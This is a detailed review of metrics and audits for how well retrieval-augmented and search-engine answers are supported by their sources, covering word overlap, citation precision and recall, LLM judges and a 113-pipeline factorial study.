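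*Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) later reported mistakes in the human labels for the Natural Questions answers. Some answers marked correct had nothing in common with the reference. Correcting the labels raised recall's correlation on that dataset only from 0.55 to 0.57.

The results for Natural Questions were:

| Model | K-Precision, correct passage (%) | Answer recall, retrieved passages (%) | Declined, irrelevant passage (%) | Declined, correct passage (%) |
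|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 94.0 | 54.0 | 92.0 | 24.8 |
| Alpaca | 69.4 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 58.0 | 98.4 | 47.4 |
| Llama-2 | 69.4 | 59.3 | 97.8 | 57.8 |

On Natural Questions, Flan-T5 had by far the highest K-Precision but a lower answer recall than GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. Adlakha and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between support and correctness. The pattern was the same on TopiOCQA, but on HotpotQA, Flan-T5 scored highest on both measures. Flan-T5 had an advantage on HotpotQA and Natural Questions because its training data had included them.

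Answer length may explain much of the apparent trade-off. Flan-T5 often wrote only the short answer, and 41.2% of its Natural Questions answers matched a reference exactly, compared with 1.4% for GPT-3.5. A longer answer is more likely to include the reference words, which raises recall. It also adds connecting words and background that may not occur in the passage, which lowers K-Precision. A model that wrote longer answers could therefore rise in the recall ranking and fall in the K-Precision ranking without becoming more accurate or less well supported.

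The amount of text an answer is compared with also affects its score. GPT-3.5's K-Precision on Natural Questions was 65.5% with the correct passage alone and 81.5% with eight retrieved passages, even though those eight included the correct passage for only 36.8% of questions. The answers also differed between the two settings, but the rise is most likely due to the larger pool of words.

### Declining to answer

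K-Precision doesn't measure whether a model should have answered at all. To test whether models answer only when they should, Adlakha and colleagues told them to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. They supplied either the correct passage or the first one ranked below the top thousand in a search, which was likely to be related to the question but unhelpful.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 declined to answer almost every time they had an irrelevant passage, but they also often declined when they had the correct one. On Natural Questions, Llama-2 declined 57.8% of the questions that its passage could answer. The difference between the two rates is more informative because it shows how much the passage affected the decision to answer. On Natural Questions, this difference was 67 percentage points for Flan-T5, 51 for GPT-3.5, 40 for Llama-2 and zero for Alpaca, which never declined.

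Flan-T5 did much worse on TopiOCQA, the dataset missing from its training. It declined to answer 40.8% of the time when given an irrelevant passage and 7.7% of the time when given the correct one. On the same dataset, GPT-3.5 declined 88.2% and 31.8% of the time, respectively.

Refusals would also score low on K-Precision, since "I don't know" rarely occurs in a passage. The researchers therefore treated the phrase as an additional passage, so a model that refused every question would have a perfect score. When they added the instruction to runs with retrieved passages, GPT-3.5's K-Precision on Natural Questions rose from 81.5% to 96.3%, while its answer recall fell from 58.0% to 34.1%. Llama-2's K-Precision fell from 83.3% to 76.5%, because it often explained its refusals in words that weren't in the passages.

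### Errors that word overlap misses

One TopiOCQA question is how fast dragonflies fly. The passage gives an average cruising speed of about 16 km/h (9.9 mph). GPT-3.5 answered "with an average cruising speed of about 10-15 miles per hour", and the annotators judged the answer as a whole only partially supported. Seven of the 11 words in that phrase occur in the passage's sentences about speed, for an overlap score of 7/11. Changing "10-15" to "10" would make the phrase a fair rounding of the passage but leave the score the same. The phrase "with average cruising speed of about 16 mph" would score 8/8, even though 16 is the speed in km/h.

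Negation causes a similar problem. Rashkin and colleagues point out that dropping "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning but leave its overlap score high. They also trained GPT-2 on replies labelled with markers for properties such as overlap and support, then used the markers to request replies with those properties. When they requested high overlap, 70.6% of the words in the replies occurred in the evidence, and a classifier rated 51.9% of the replies as supported. When they requested support, overlap was similar, at 72.6%, but the classifier rated 69.7% as supported. The comparison favours the second set of replies, because the same classifier had supplied the support markers used in training. Even so, overlap scores alone would have made the two sets look about equally well supported.

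Some variants remove very common words and reduce the others to their stems, so "opens" can match "open". *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Few-Shot Generation of Content-Grounded QA Conversations* (2024) does both. But many standard lists of common words include "not", and removing it from both texts would make a sentence and its opposite identical. The study also used a separate model to check factual consistency.

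Higher overlap can even be a sign that an answer is unsupported. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) tested detectors that need little computing power on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs faithful answers with false ones generated to sound plausible. On the question-answering and dialogue tasks, the false answers tended to overlap more with the source than the faithful ones. K-Precision worked for Adlakha and colleagues because many of the unsupported answers in their sample contained words the passage lacked. It fails when the error reuses the passage's words, as in the library example.

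### Is overlap still a useful baseline?

Word overlap is useful for choosing the better supported of two answers to the same question, but much less so for deciding whether a single answer is supported. Ispas and colleagues tested K-Precision on WikiEval, which has 50 questions about Wikipedia pages. GPT-3.5 had answered each question once with the relevant text and once without, and two people had chosen the more faithful answer. K-Precision matched their choice on 96% of the questions. The published figure was 95% for RAGAS, software that uses a language model to check an answer claim by claim, but a difference that small is meaningless with 50 questions.

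These pairs were easy, because an answer written without the text will often use different words and facts. But no cut-off score separated the two groups cleanly, because faithful answers scored above 0.5 and many unfaithful ones scored near the middle of the scale. When Ispas and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to check each statement, it gave a score of 1 to nearly every faithful answer and to few unfaithful ones.

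Evidence from conversations also favours this family of measures. *MTRAG* (2025) found that both RAGAS and a version of K-Precision based on BERTScore correlated well with human ratings of faithfulness. BERTScore precision had done much worse than exact word matching in the study by Adlakha and colleagues, so the best measure may differ between datasets. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), the successor to *MTRAG*, still reports an algorithmic score alongside language models' judgements.

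Language models are a better choice than word overlap when accuracy matters more than cost. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, conclude that language models commonly agree best with human judgements. Some researchers now use both methods. For example, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses word overlap to compare answers with references, and RAGAS to check whether the retrieved passages support the answers.

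Overlap scores also need a cut-off to classify answers as supported or unsupported, and the choice of cut-off can make the scores look more accurate than they are. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tests ROUGE-L and BERTScore, computed against reference answers, at every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It reports one result with the cut-off that best fits all the human labels and another with a cut-off chosen on separate data. The second result is a fairer estimate of how a score would perform on new answers.

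An answer could score better on support by saying less, even if the check were perfect. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared ways of fixing 916 answers that a detector had flagged. Deleting the suspect claims reduced judged hallucination the most, while rewriting them preserved the most content. Deleting every word that doesn't occur in the passage would give an answer perfect K-Precision, even if the remaining words no longer answered the question.

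## Fluency and citation support in generative search engines

Search engines that write their own answers usually attach citations, so a reader can open the cited page and judge whether it supports the answer instead of counting shared words. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, paid people to do this for answers from the commercial products Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They collected the answers in February and March 2023, so the scores are long out of date, but later audits still use versions of their two citation measures.

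Each engine received 1,450 queries. Nearly half came from Natural Questions, and the rest included how-to searches, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?". Another 300 came from the ELI5 forum. Half were old posts, and half were new ones that the team sent to the engines as soon as they appeared, before any search engine could have indexed the replies.

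The 34 raters worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had passed a screening test. They first read each answer without its citations and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was fluent, and that it was helpful and informative. The usefulness score therefore reflects their impression before they had checked any claims. They then set aside sentences that make no claim about the world, such as a question to the user, and opened the cited pages to judge whether these supported each remaining sentence.

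### Working out citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, out of all sentences that make a claim about the world. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of citations and *T<sub>fs</sub>* is the number that fully support their sentence. *T<sub>ps</sub>* is the number that support part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. This rule avoids penalising an engine for combining two sources.

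Suppose an engine writes four sentences about a library, with five citations to pages A to D:

| Sentence | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library opens at nine on weekdays. | A | A gives the opening time | yes | 1 of 1 |
| It closes at six and lends laptops. | A, B | A gives the closing time, B mentions the laptops | yes | 2 of 2 |
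| Membership is free for students and pensioners. | C, D | C mentions only students, D describes another library | no | 0 of 2 |
| The building dates from 1908. | none | – | no | – |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 50%, and citation precision is 3/5, or 60%. The citation to page C does not count as a supporting citation because neither C nor D covers pensioners. Deleting the citations to C and D would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 50%. The text would be no better supported, and the reader would lose a page that confirms half of the third sentence.

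### What the raters found

Averaged over the four engines, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. The same answers scored 4.48 out of 5 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness.

| Engine | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Similarity to source (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 30.0 |
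| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 28.6 |

YouChat lowered the average recall considerably because it often gave no citations at all. The other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was similar on new and old forum questions, at about 46% and 48.5%, even though 17.6% of answers to the old questions cited a page from the forum itself.

The precision average is less reliable than it looks. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, used the released labels, which cover 12,681 sentence-citation pairs. Raters marked 52% of these as full support, 11% as partial and 36% as none. Even if partial support counted, precision over all pairs would be only 64%. One possible reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues defined precision for each answer, so an answer with one good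 citation may count as much as one with ten bad ones.

The best-known finding is that engines with better citations seemed less useful. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reported these Pearson correlations:

| | Fluency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | -0.76 | -0.53 |
| Citation precision | -0.84 | -0.96 |

The final version relies only on the correlation of -0.96 between precision and usefulness, which was wise, because each correlation rests on just four points, one for each engine. If two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are measured at four points, every correlation between -1 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a correlation at least as strong as *r* is therefore 1 - |*r*|, which is 4% for -0.96 but 47% for -0.53. Leaving out YouChat also changes the correlation between recall and usefulness from -0.53 to +0.96, while the correlation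 between precision and usefulness stays negative whichever engine is left out.

Grouping the same ratings by type of question instead of by engine reverses the relationship. Across the 12 groups of queries, usefulness correlates with citation recall at about +0.92 and with citation precision at about +0.74. Essay questions scored 4.38 for usefulness and 44.3% for recall, while questions with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph scored 4.62 and 65.9%. When a web page answers the question directly, an engine can easily write an answer that is both useful and well supported. The negative correlation across engines therefore reflects how four products differed in 2023, and is not by itself a reason to distrust an answer that seems helpful. Neither grouping shows whether the more helpful answers from a single engine had worse citations.

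### Copying as an explanation

Liu and colleagues suggest that the engines with more precise citations copied more from their sources. Copied text is almost always supported, but it may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased web pages about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but its answer was mostly irrelevant. YouChat's answer to the same question was relevant but had no citations.

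The raters pasted in the sentences that had convinced them a page supported the engine's sentence. To measure copying, the team compared these with the engine's sentence using BLEU, a score for shared word sequences. Engines with higher BLEU scores had higher citation precision, with a correlation of 0.80. This correlation is again based on only four engines, and it is positive only because of Bing Chat. Among the other three, it is about -0.4. Perplexity.ai copied least, yet it had the highest recall and the second-highest precision. Copying convincingly explains Bing Chat's results but not the differences among the other engines.

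Better evidence comes from *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), which compares answers at several points between pure extracts and free writing. The freest answers, written by GPT-4 with a search tool, were rated over 200% more useful than extractive answers made up of snippets from the sources, but the share of text with supporting citations was over 50% lower. People also took three times as long to check a cited sentence in the freest answers as in a separate set of answers built from quotations, and readers in a hurry are more likely to skip a slow check. Liu and colleagues believed it was possible to build engines that are useful and also cite reliably, although training models to score well on support also tends to push them towards copying.

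### Medical answers

A more basic citation failure is a source that doesn't exist. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an audit of medical answers that used a pipeline called SourceCheckup. The pipeline generates questions like those on medical forums, splits each answer into statements and uses a language model to compare them with the sources the answer cites. The audit covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. Four of the models invented a significant share of their web addresses. The fifth, GPT-4 with a web search, did not, but about 30% of its statements had no support in the sources it cited. The pipeline doesn't rate style, so it can't show whether more fluent answers were better supported.

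*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's decision. For example, a small trial in mice might fully support a claim but still be a poor reason to change a patient's treatment.

Search seems to have largely eliminated invented sources, at least in specialised products. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for doctors, gave in response to 150 prompts. It confirmed no invented references, and most of the sources were recent articles in prominent journals. But it did not test whether the articles supported the tool's claims, and the GPT-4 result shows that real sources don't guarantee this.

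### Research agents

The largest recent audit, *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), covers systems that run many searches and then write a long report. It tested nine public search engines and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. GPT-5 split each answer into statements, discarded those irrelevant to the question and checked each remaining statement against every source the system had listed, making about 80,000 judgements.

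A statement counts as unsupported if no listed source supports it. This test is looser than citation recall because the system doesn't have to cite the supporting source for that statement. It is also stricter in one way, because GPT-5 judged each source separately. In the library example, no single page supports "It closes at six and lends laptops", so the sentence would count as unsupported unless GPT-5 first split it into two statements.

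Venkit and colleagues also measured confidence, but only on the debate questions. They called an answer overconfident if it gave one side of the debate and did so in the most confident tone on a five-point scale. The results for six of the systems were:

| System | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 15.2% |
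| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 16.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 19.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 5.6% |

A cautious tone did not indicate good support. The agents from Copilot and Perplexity were the least often overconfident but had the most unsupported statements, while GPT-5's agent had by far the fewest unsupported statements and a middling rate of overconfidence. Six systems are too few to show that cautious answers are less well supported. Copilot's overconfidence rate of zero also makes it look better than it was, because 94.8% of its debate answers gave only one side.

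The gap between GPT-5's agent and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are doubtful. GPT-5's judgements had a correlation of only 0.62 with human labels on 100 statement-source pairs. The team left out about 15% of the linked pages because it could not read them, often due to paywalls, so a statement supported only by a paywalled page would count as unsupported. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its table. Oddly, 58% of the citations from Perplexity's agent were accurate, yet almost none of its statements were supported. GPT-5 discarded more than three-quarters of this agent's statements as irrelevant, which could explain the mismatch if most of the accurate citations belonged to those statements.

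### Support judgements at TREC

Human judgements on a similar scale come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 questions from Bing's search logs and 45 sets of answers from competing teams. Assessors made about 11,000 judgements of whether a cited passage fully, partially or did not support the sentence citing it. They judged only the first passage each sentence cited so that they could cover more questions.

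Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences. In the library example, the first sentence earns 1 point, the next two earn 0.5 each and the last earns nothing. Weighted precision is 2/3, or 67%, and weighted recall is 2/4, or 50%. Under the strictest reading of the DeepTRACE method, only one of the five citations would count, for an accuracy of 20%. All three percentages describe the same answer, so the percentages from these audits can't be compared to show whether citations have improved since 2023.

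For 22 of the questions, assessors worked without help, and GPT-4o judged the same 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a passage:

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 36% | 18% |

GPT-4o labeled pairs as having no support about half as often as the assessors did. When the labels are converted into points, overall precision is 0.64 using GPT-4o's labels and 0.53 using the assessors'. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for 56% of pairs. Agreement rose to 72% on the other 14 questions, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, probably in part because they deferred to the model.

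The human labels are not a perfect standard either. Another person judged 537 of the pairs again and agreed more often with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessor (0.07), though both values are low. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a model can reliably replace human judges. Their results justify this for ranking systems, because GPT-4o and the assessors put the 45 sets of answers in a similar order, but not for deciding whether a single sentence is supported. The assessors rated only support, so these data don't show whether fluent answers had better citations.

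TREC's current rules give no recall credit to uncited parts of an answer, but teams can still raise precision by deleting citations. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, used a model to remove every citation it judged unsupportive. On practice questions, this raised precision from 0.725 to 0.926, while recall stayed at 0.731. In their submitted answers, 24.3% of the parts had no citation. Their system built each sentence from a claim already tied to a document, and they admit the result can be a list of facts with weak transitions, which is similar to the 2023 complaint about copied answers.

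### Newer models and the same trade-off

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports a small test which suggests that stronger models have not removed the tension between relevance and support. It compared four ways of answering 47 scientific questions, each supplied with ten documents. Two gave the full documents to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The other two gave selected extracts to a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and one of these also removed weak extracts before writing and weak citations afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the answers with RAGAS, which checks them claim by claim.

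| System | Relevance | Support from all ten documents | Support from cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.646 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
| Gemma, selected extracts | 0.531 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Gemma, with filtering | 0.476 | 0.784 | 0.758 |

The four systems rank in exactly opposite orders on relevance and on support from cited documents. But there are again only four systems, and the pattern arises partly because the relevance score penalises systems for declining to answer, as the filtered system did when its extracts lacked the answer. The filtered system's small gain in support over the unfiltered one was not statistically significant, and a single model judged both.

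Among the larger models, 90.4% of the documents GPT-5.5 cited and all of those Claude cited were relevant by the organisers' measure, but these documents didn't support many of the claims in the answers. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models mostly answered from memory. That is plausible, but low support doesn't prove it, because a model can also make unsupported claims by misreading a document it used.

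### What a citation can show

Even when a cited source supports a sentence, the model may not have used that source to write it. Wallat and colleagues point out that some systems write the whole answer first and then search for matching sources. Others retrieve documents, write an answer from them and then run a separate search for pages to cite. Because both designs add citations after the answer is written, the citations can't reflect how the model produced it. The experiment by Wallat and colleagues showed that citations a model writes along with its text can also be unfaithful.

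An engine that wrote every sentence from memory could therefore score 100% on both citation recall and citation precision if it then found pages that agreed. Readers can still use such a citation to confirm a fact, but it gives them little reason to expect the engine's answers to change when its sources do. If the library changed its opening hours and updated its page, the engine could keep giving the old hours.

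Liu raised this problem in a Stanford HAI article, saying it was unclear how often the engines relied on what they had retrieved and how often they generated content of their own. The article presents the 2023 audit as a way to explore that question, but the raters saw only finished answers and web pages, so their scores measure whether the pages support the answers, not whether the engines used them. The audit's best hint that an engine used the retrieved pages is Bing Chat's close paraphrasing, which also made its answers less useful. A model could easily produce a short, common fact from memory, but it is unlikely to reproduce a long sentence from an obscure page without having that page as input.

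An answer's citations can also be accurate without covering its most important claim. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites documents for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but gives no source for "three months", the only fact the reader asked for. If the cited documents do mention the novel, citation precision is still 100%.

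## Claim-by-claim checking across 113 retrieval pipelines

Most current tools measure support by splitting an answer into claims and checking each one against the retrieved passages, including claims without citations. This method has largely replaced K-Precision and other word-overlap scores. In October 2026, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* applied it to 113 versions of a question-answering system and found that the versions with better retrieval did not produce better-supported answers.

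### From an answer to a score

The check depends on entailment. A passage entails a claim if someone with ordinary background knowledge who accepted the passage would conclude that the claim is true. It contradicts the claim if they would conclude that the claim is false. If they couldn't tell, the relation is neutral. Entailment allows for rewording, so "The library opens at nine on weekdays" entails "On Monday you can enter from 9 a.m.", although their word-overlap score was 1/8.

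For an answer with *M* claims, the support score is the share that the passages entail:

$$\text{support score} = \frac{\text{number of entailed claims}}{M}$$

Suppose the passages say: "The library opens at nine on weekdays and closes at six. Students can join free of charge. Members may borrow ten books at a time." A system answers: "On weekdays you can enter from 9 a.m. and stay until 6 p.m. Students join for free and can borrow twelve books at a time. The building dates from 1908." This contains five claims:

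| Claim | Relation to the passages | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The library opens at 9 a.m. on weekdays | entailment | yes |
| The library closes at 6 p.m. on weekdays | entailment | yes |
| Students can join for free | entailment | yes |
| Student members can borrow twelve books at a time | contradiction | no |
| The library building dates from 1908 | neutral | no |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. It would be the same if the building really did date from 1908, because the passages don't contain that fact. It would also be the same if the user had asked only how many books students can borrow, because every claim has equal weight.

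The score also depends on how a tool divides the answer and what it checks for. Checking whole sentences would give 1/3, because the second and third sentences each contain something unsupported. Checking only for contradictions would give 4/5.

### Trained checkers and prompted judges

Some checkers are small models trained specifically to judge support. *AlignScore* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) trains a 355-million-parameter model on examples from seven tasks, including entailment, paraphrasing and question answering. The model compares each sentence of the answer with every piece of the source, which is cut into pieces of about 350 tokens. The method keeps each sentence's best score and averages them. A sentence that combines facts from two distant parts of the source can therefore look unsupported.

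Claims that combine several facts are hard for small checkers, even when all the facts are in one text. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) therefore used training documents, written by GPT-4, in which a claim was supported only by two sentences together. Deleting one of those sentences made the claim unsupported. The resulting 770-million-parameter checker was about as accurate as GPT-4 on a collection of human-labelled datasets, at roughly 1/400 of the cost.

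RAGAS instead prompts a general language model to list the claims and judge each one. A developer can switch to a stronger judge without any training, but the scores may then change even if the answers don't.

### How well checkers agree with people

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a standard test for checkers, contains nearly 18,000 answers from six language models. The models answered questions, summarised news articles and described businesses from structured data. Annotators marked the exact words in each answer that contradicted the source or added something it didn't contain.

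In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) compared checkers on this corpus using F1, which balances the share of a checker's warnings that are right against the share of unsupported answers it catches. Prompted GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.4%, while a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth scored 78.7%. Their own checker, with about 400 million parameters, scored 79.2%. Both trained checkers had learned from answers written by the same six models and labelled by the same annotators as the test answers, so their advantage would probably be smaller on new material.

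*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* gives a more recent comparison, using RAGAS with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Two experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 1 for support, without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers also tested two Claude models on other samples:

| Raters | Answers | Correlation | Scores within 0.1 of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 50 | 0.96 | 80% |
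| First expert and GPT-5.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | 80 | 0.42 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1 | 220 | 0.44 | 51% |

The figure for Sonnet is a Spearman correlation and the others are Pearson correlations. Surprisingly, GPT-5.1's scores agreed much more closely with the experts' scores than with those of the other models. Part of the reason may be that the samples differed and that Opus gave each answer one of five overall scores, while RAGAS counted claims. The results justify using GPT-5.1 to tell well-supported answers from badly supported ones, but a score of 0.75 from one judge is not equivalent to 0.75 from another.

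Small differences between systems are even less reliable. The researchers took 123 pairs of answers from different configurations, mostly with similar RAGAS scores, and asked two language models which answer in each pair was better supported. The models rated 79% of the comparisons as ties. Ranking the 12 configurations by the remaining preferences gave a Spearman correlation of -0.36 with their RAGAS ranking. This is a good reason not to rank systems on a difference of a few hundredths, though with so many ties it doesn't show that the RAGAS ranking is backwards.

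*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that uses several judges to reduce its dependence on any one of them. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to summarize the document or answer a question about it. The judges reject answers that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. They then pass an answer only if the document supports all of it, so the library answer above would get zero instead of 0.6.

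In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second version with new judges in *The FACTS Benchmark Suite*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. The top score when the first version launched was 83.6%, but the two versions' scores can't be compared because the judges changed. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average across the suite's four tests but did worse than its predecessor on this one, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily stay closer to its documents.

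### How the 113 pipelines differed

Developers usually test one improvement to a retrieval system at a time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* instead tested many combinations, using a factorial design, in which several choices vary at once. The researchers varied eight:

- the embedding model, which turns text into vectors
- how the system cuts documents into passages
- enrichment, such as adding summaries or context to passages before indexing them
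- whether the search uses vectors alone or also matches words
- query augmentation, which rewrites or expands the question before the search
- reranking, which reorders the results
- whether the system compresses the passages
- a gate, which filters or verifies the evidence before the final answer

Each choice had two to five options, giving 30,720 possible combinations. Running them all would have cost about $600,000 in model fees, so the researchers used an algorithm to pick 242 that would give the most precise estimates of each choice's effect. They dropped 63 because an enrichment method had shown no benefit in an earlier test, and 12 more failed. That left 167 configurations with a retrieval score. They measured support for 122 configurations, and 113 had both scores. GPT-5.1 wrote and judged all the answers.

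The retrieval score was NDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents among the first ten results, and more credit the higher they appear. If *r<sub>i</sub>* is the relevance of the document in position *i*, then

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the ideal order}}$$

If a question has only one relevant document, with a relevance of 1, the score is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks third, and 0 when it is missing from the top ten.

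### Retrieval quality and support were unrelated

Across the 113 configurations, the Pearson correlation between retrieval quality and support was -0.01. Only 17 configurations did well on both measures by the researchers' thresholds. Seven had strong retrieval but weak support, and six had weak retrieval but strong support. The correlation was also close to zero when the researchers separated the support scores by dataset: -0.03 for HotpotQA, -0.05 for MuSiQue and 0.10 for SQuAD v2.

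Retrieval quality and support depended on different parts of the system. The choice of embedding model accounted for about 16% of the variation in retrieval quality and enrichment for 14%, but each accounted for less than 2% of the variation in support. Query augmentation and the gate each accounted for about 22% of the variation in support. These shares can overlap because the tested combinations weren't perfectly balanced. Configurations with a gate that drafts answers and then verifies them had an average support score of 0.811, compared with 0.691 for those with no gate. Configurations that compressed the passages averaged 0.702, while those that didn't averaged 0.775.

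The correlation is near zero partly because of how support is defined. A checker compares an answer with the passages the search returned, so an answer that accurately repeats an irrelevant passage gets a full score. Some correlation would still not be surprising, because a model given poor passages has more gaps to fill from memory, and those additions would lower the score.

The study could easily have missed such a relationship, because it measured retrieval quality on 93 questions and support on another 56. The correlation therefore shows whether configurations that searched well for the first set wrote well-supported answers to the second, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer had better support when its own search went well. Separating the datasets doesn't solve this, because the researchers compared each dataset's support scores with the same overall retrieval score.

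The range of systems was also narrower than the design suggests. Technical failures removed every configuration with the smallest embedding model, MiniLM-L6, from the support measurements. In a separate experiment in the paper, a fast, simple pipeline using this model had an NDCG@10 of 0.541, while three more elaborate pipelines scored between 0.804 and 0.860. When GPT-5.1 answered the same 43 questions from each pipeline's documents with the same prompt, the simple pipeline also had the lowest support, at 0.565 compared with 0.687 to 0.765. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote better-supported answers from every set of documents, but the simple pipeline still came last. Very poor retrieval probably reduces support, even if the differences among reasonably good retrievers have little effect.

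Configurations that broke each question into sub-questions averaged 0.645 for support, compared with 0.778 for those that left the question intact. The researchers suggest that splitting the questions led to less relevant passages being retrieved. If they are right, retrieval quality does affect support, and measuring the two on different questions hid the effect.

### The missing comparison with correct answers

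The correlation of -0.01 concerns search quality and does not show whether well-supported answers are more often correct. The paper does not report how support correlates with correctness, although several of its tables include both.

The largest of these tables compares versions of one pipeline that differ in how they check and refine their evidence. For 16 versions, it gives a support score for the pipeline's own answer and the share of answers that exactly match the reference. The correlation between support score and match rate is about 0.08. The version with the highest support score (0.905) matched the reference on 9.3% of questions, while the version with the most matches (18.6%) had a support score of 0.894.

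These figures are inconclusive. They correspond to between four and eight correct answers out of 43, so one or two questions could change the ranking. Exact match is also a poor measure of correctness for full-sentence answers, as Adlakha and colleagues found.

The paper also compares two pipelines searching 200,000 documents, using a more forgiving measure, word-level F1 against the reference answers. The lighter pipeline's support was 0.04 to 0.08 higher on all three datasets, but its F1 was lower on two of them. None of these differences was statistically significant.

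A small side test shows how models can give correct answers that the retrieved documents don't support. The researchers asked 17 general-knowledge questions but searched a collection of texts about AI, which didn't contain the answers. With a strict prompt, the model declined to answer 11 questions and matched the reference on one. With a looser prompt that still told it to use only the context, it never declined and matched the reference on six. The extra correct answers almost certainly came from the model's training data, so a support checker should mark them as unsupported.

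### Prompts and answer length

The wording of the prompt can change the support score more than the choice of pipeline does. In one test with the same questions and pipeline, asking for one concise sentence gave an average score of 0.613. Asking the model to cite a passage for every claim, and to say when the context was insufficient, raised it to 0.774.

In the paper's main comparison of complete pipelines, each pipeline used its own instructions, so the scores reflect how it wrote its answers as well as which documents it retrieved. A direct pipeline scored 0.739, and one that repeatedly checked and refined its evidence scored 0.911. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the documents from each pipeline and used the same prompt for both, the scores were 0.758 and 0.765. Almost all of the second pipeline's apparent advantage therefore came from how it wrote its answers rather than from its documents.

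A further test varied only the length that the prompt asked for:

| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Support score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

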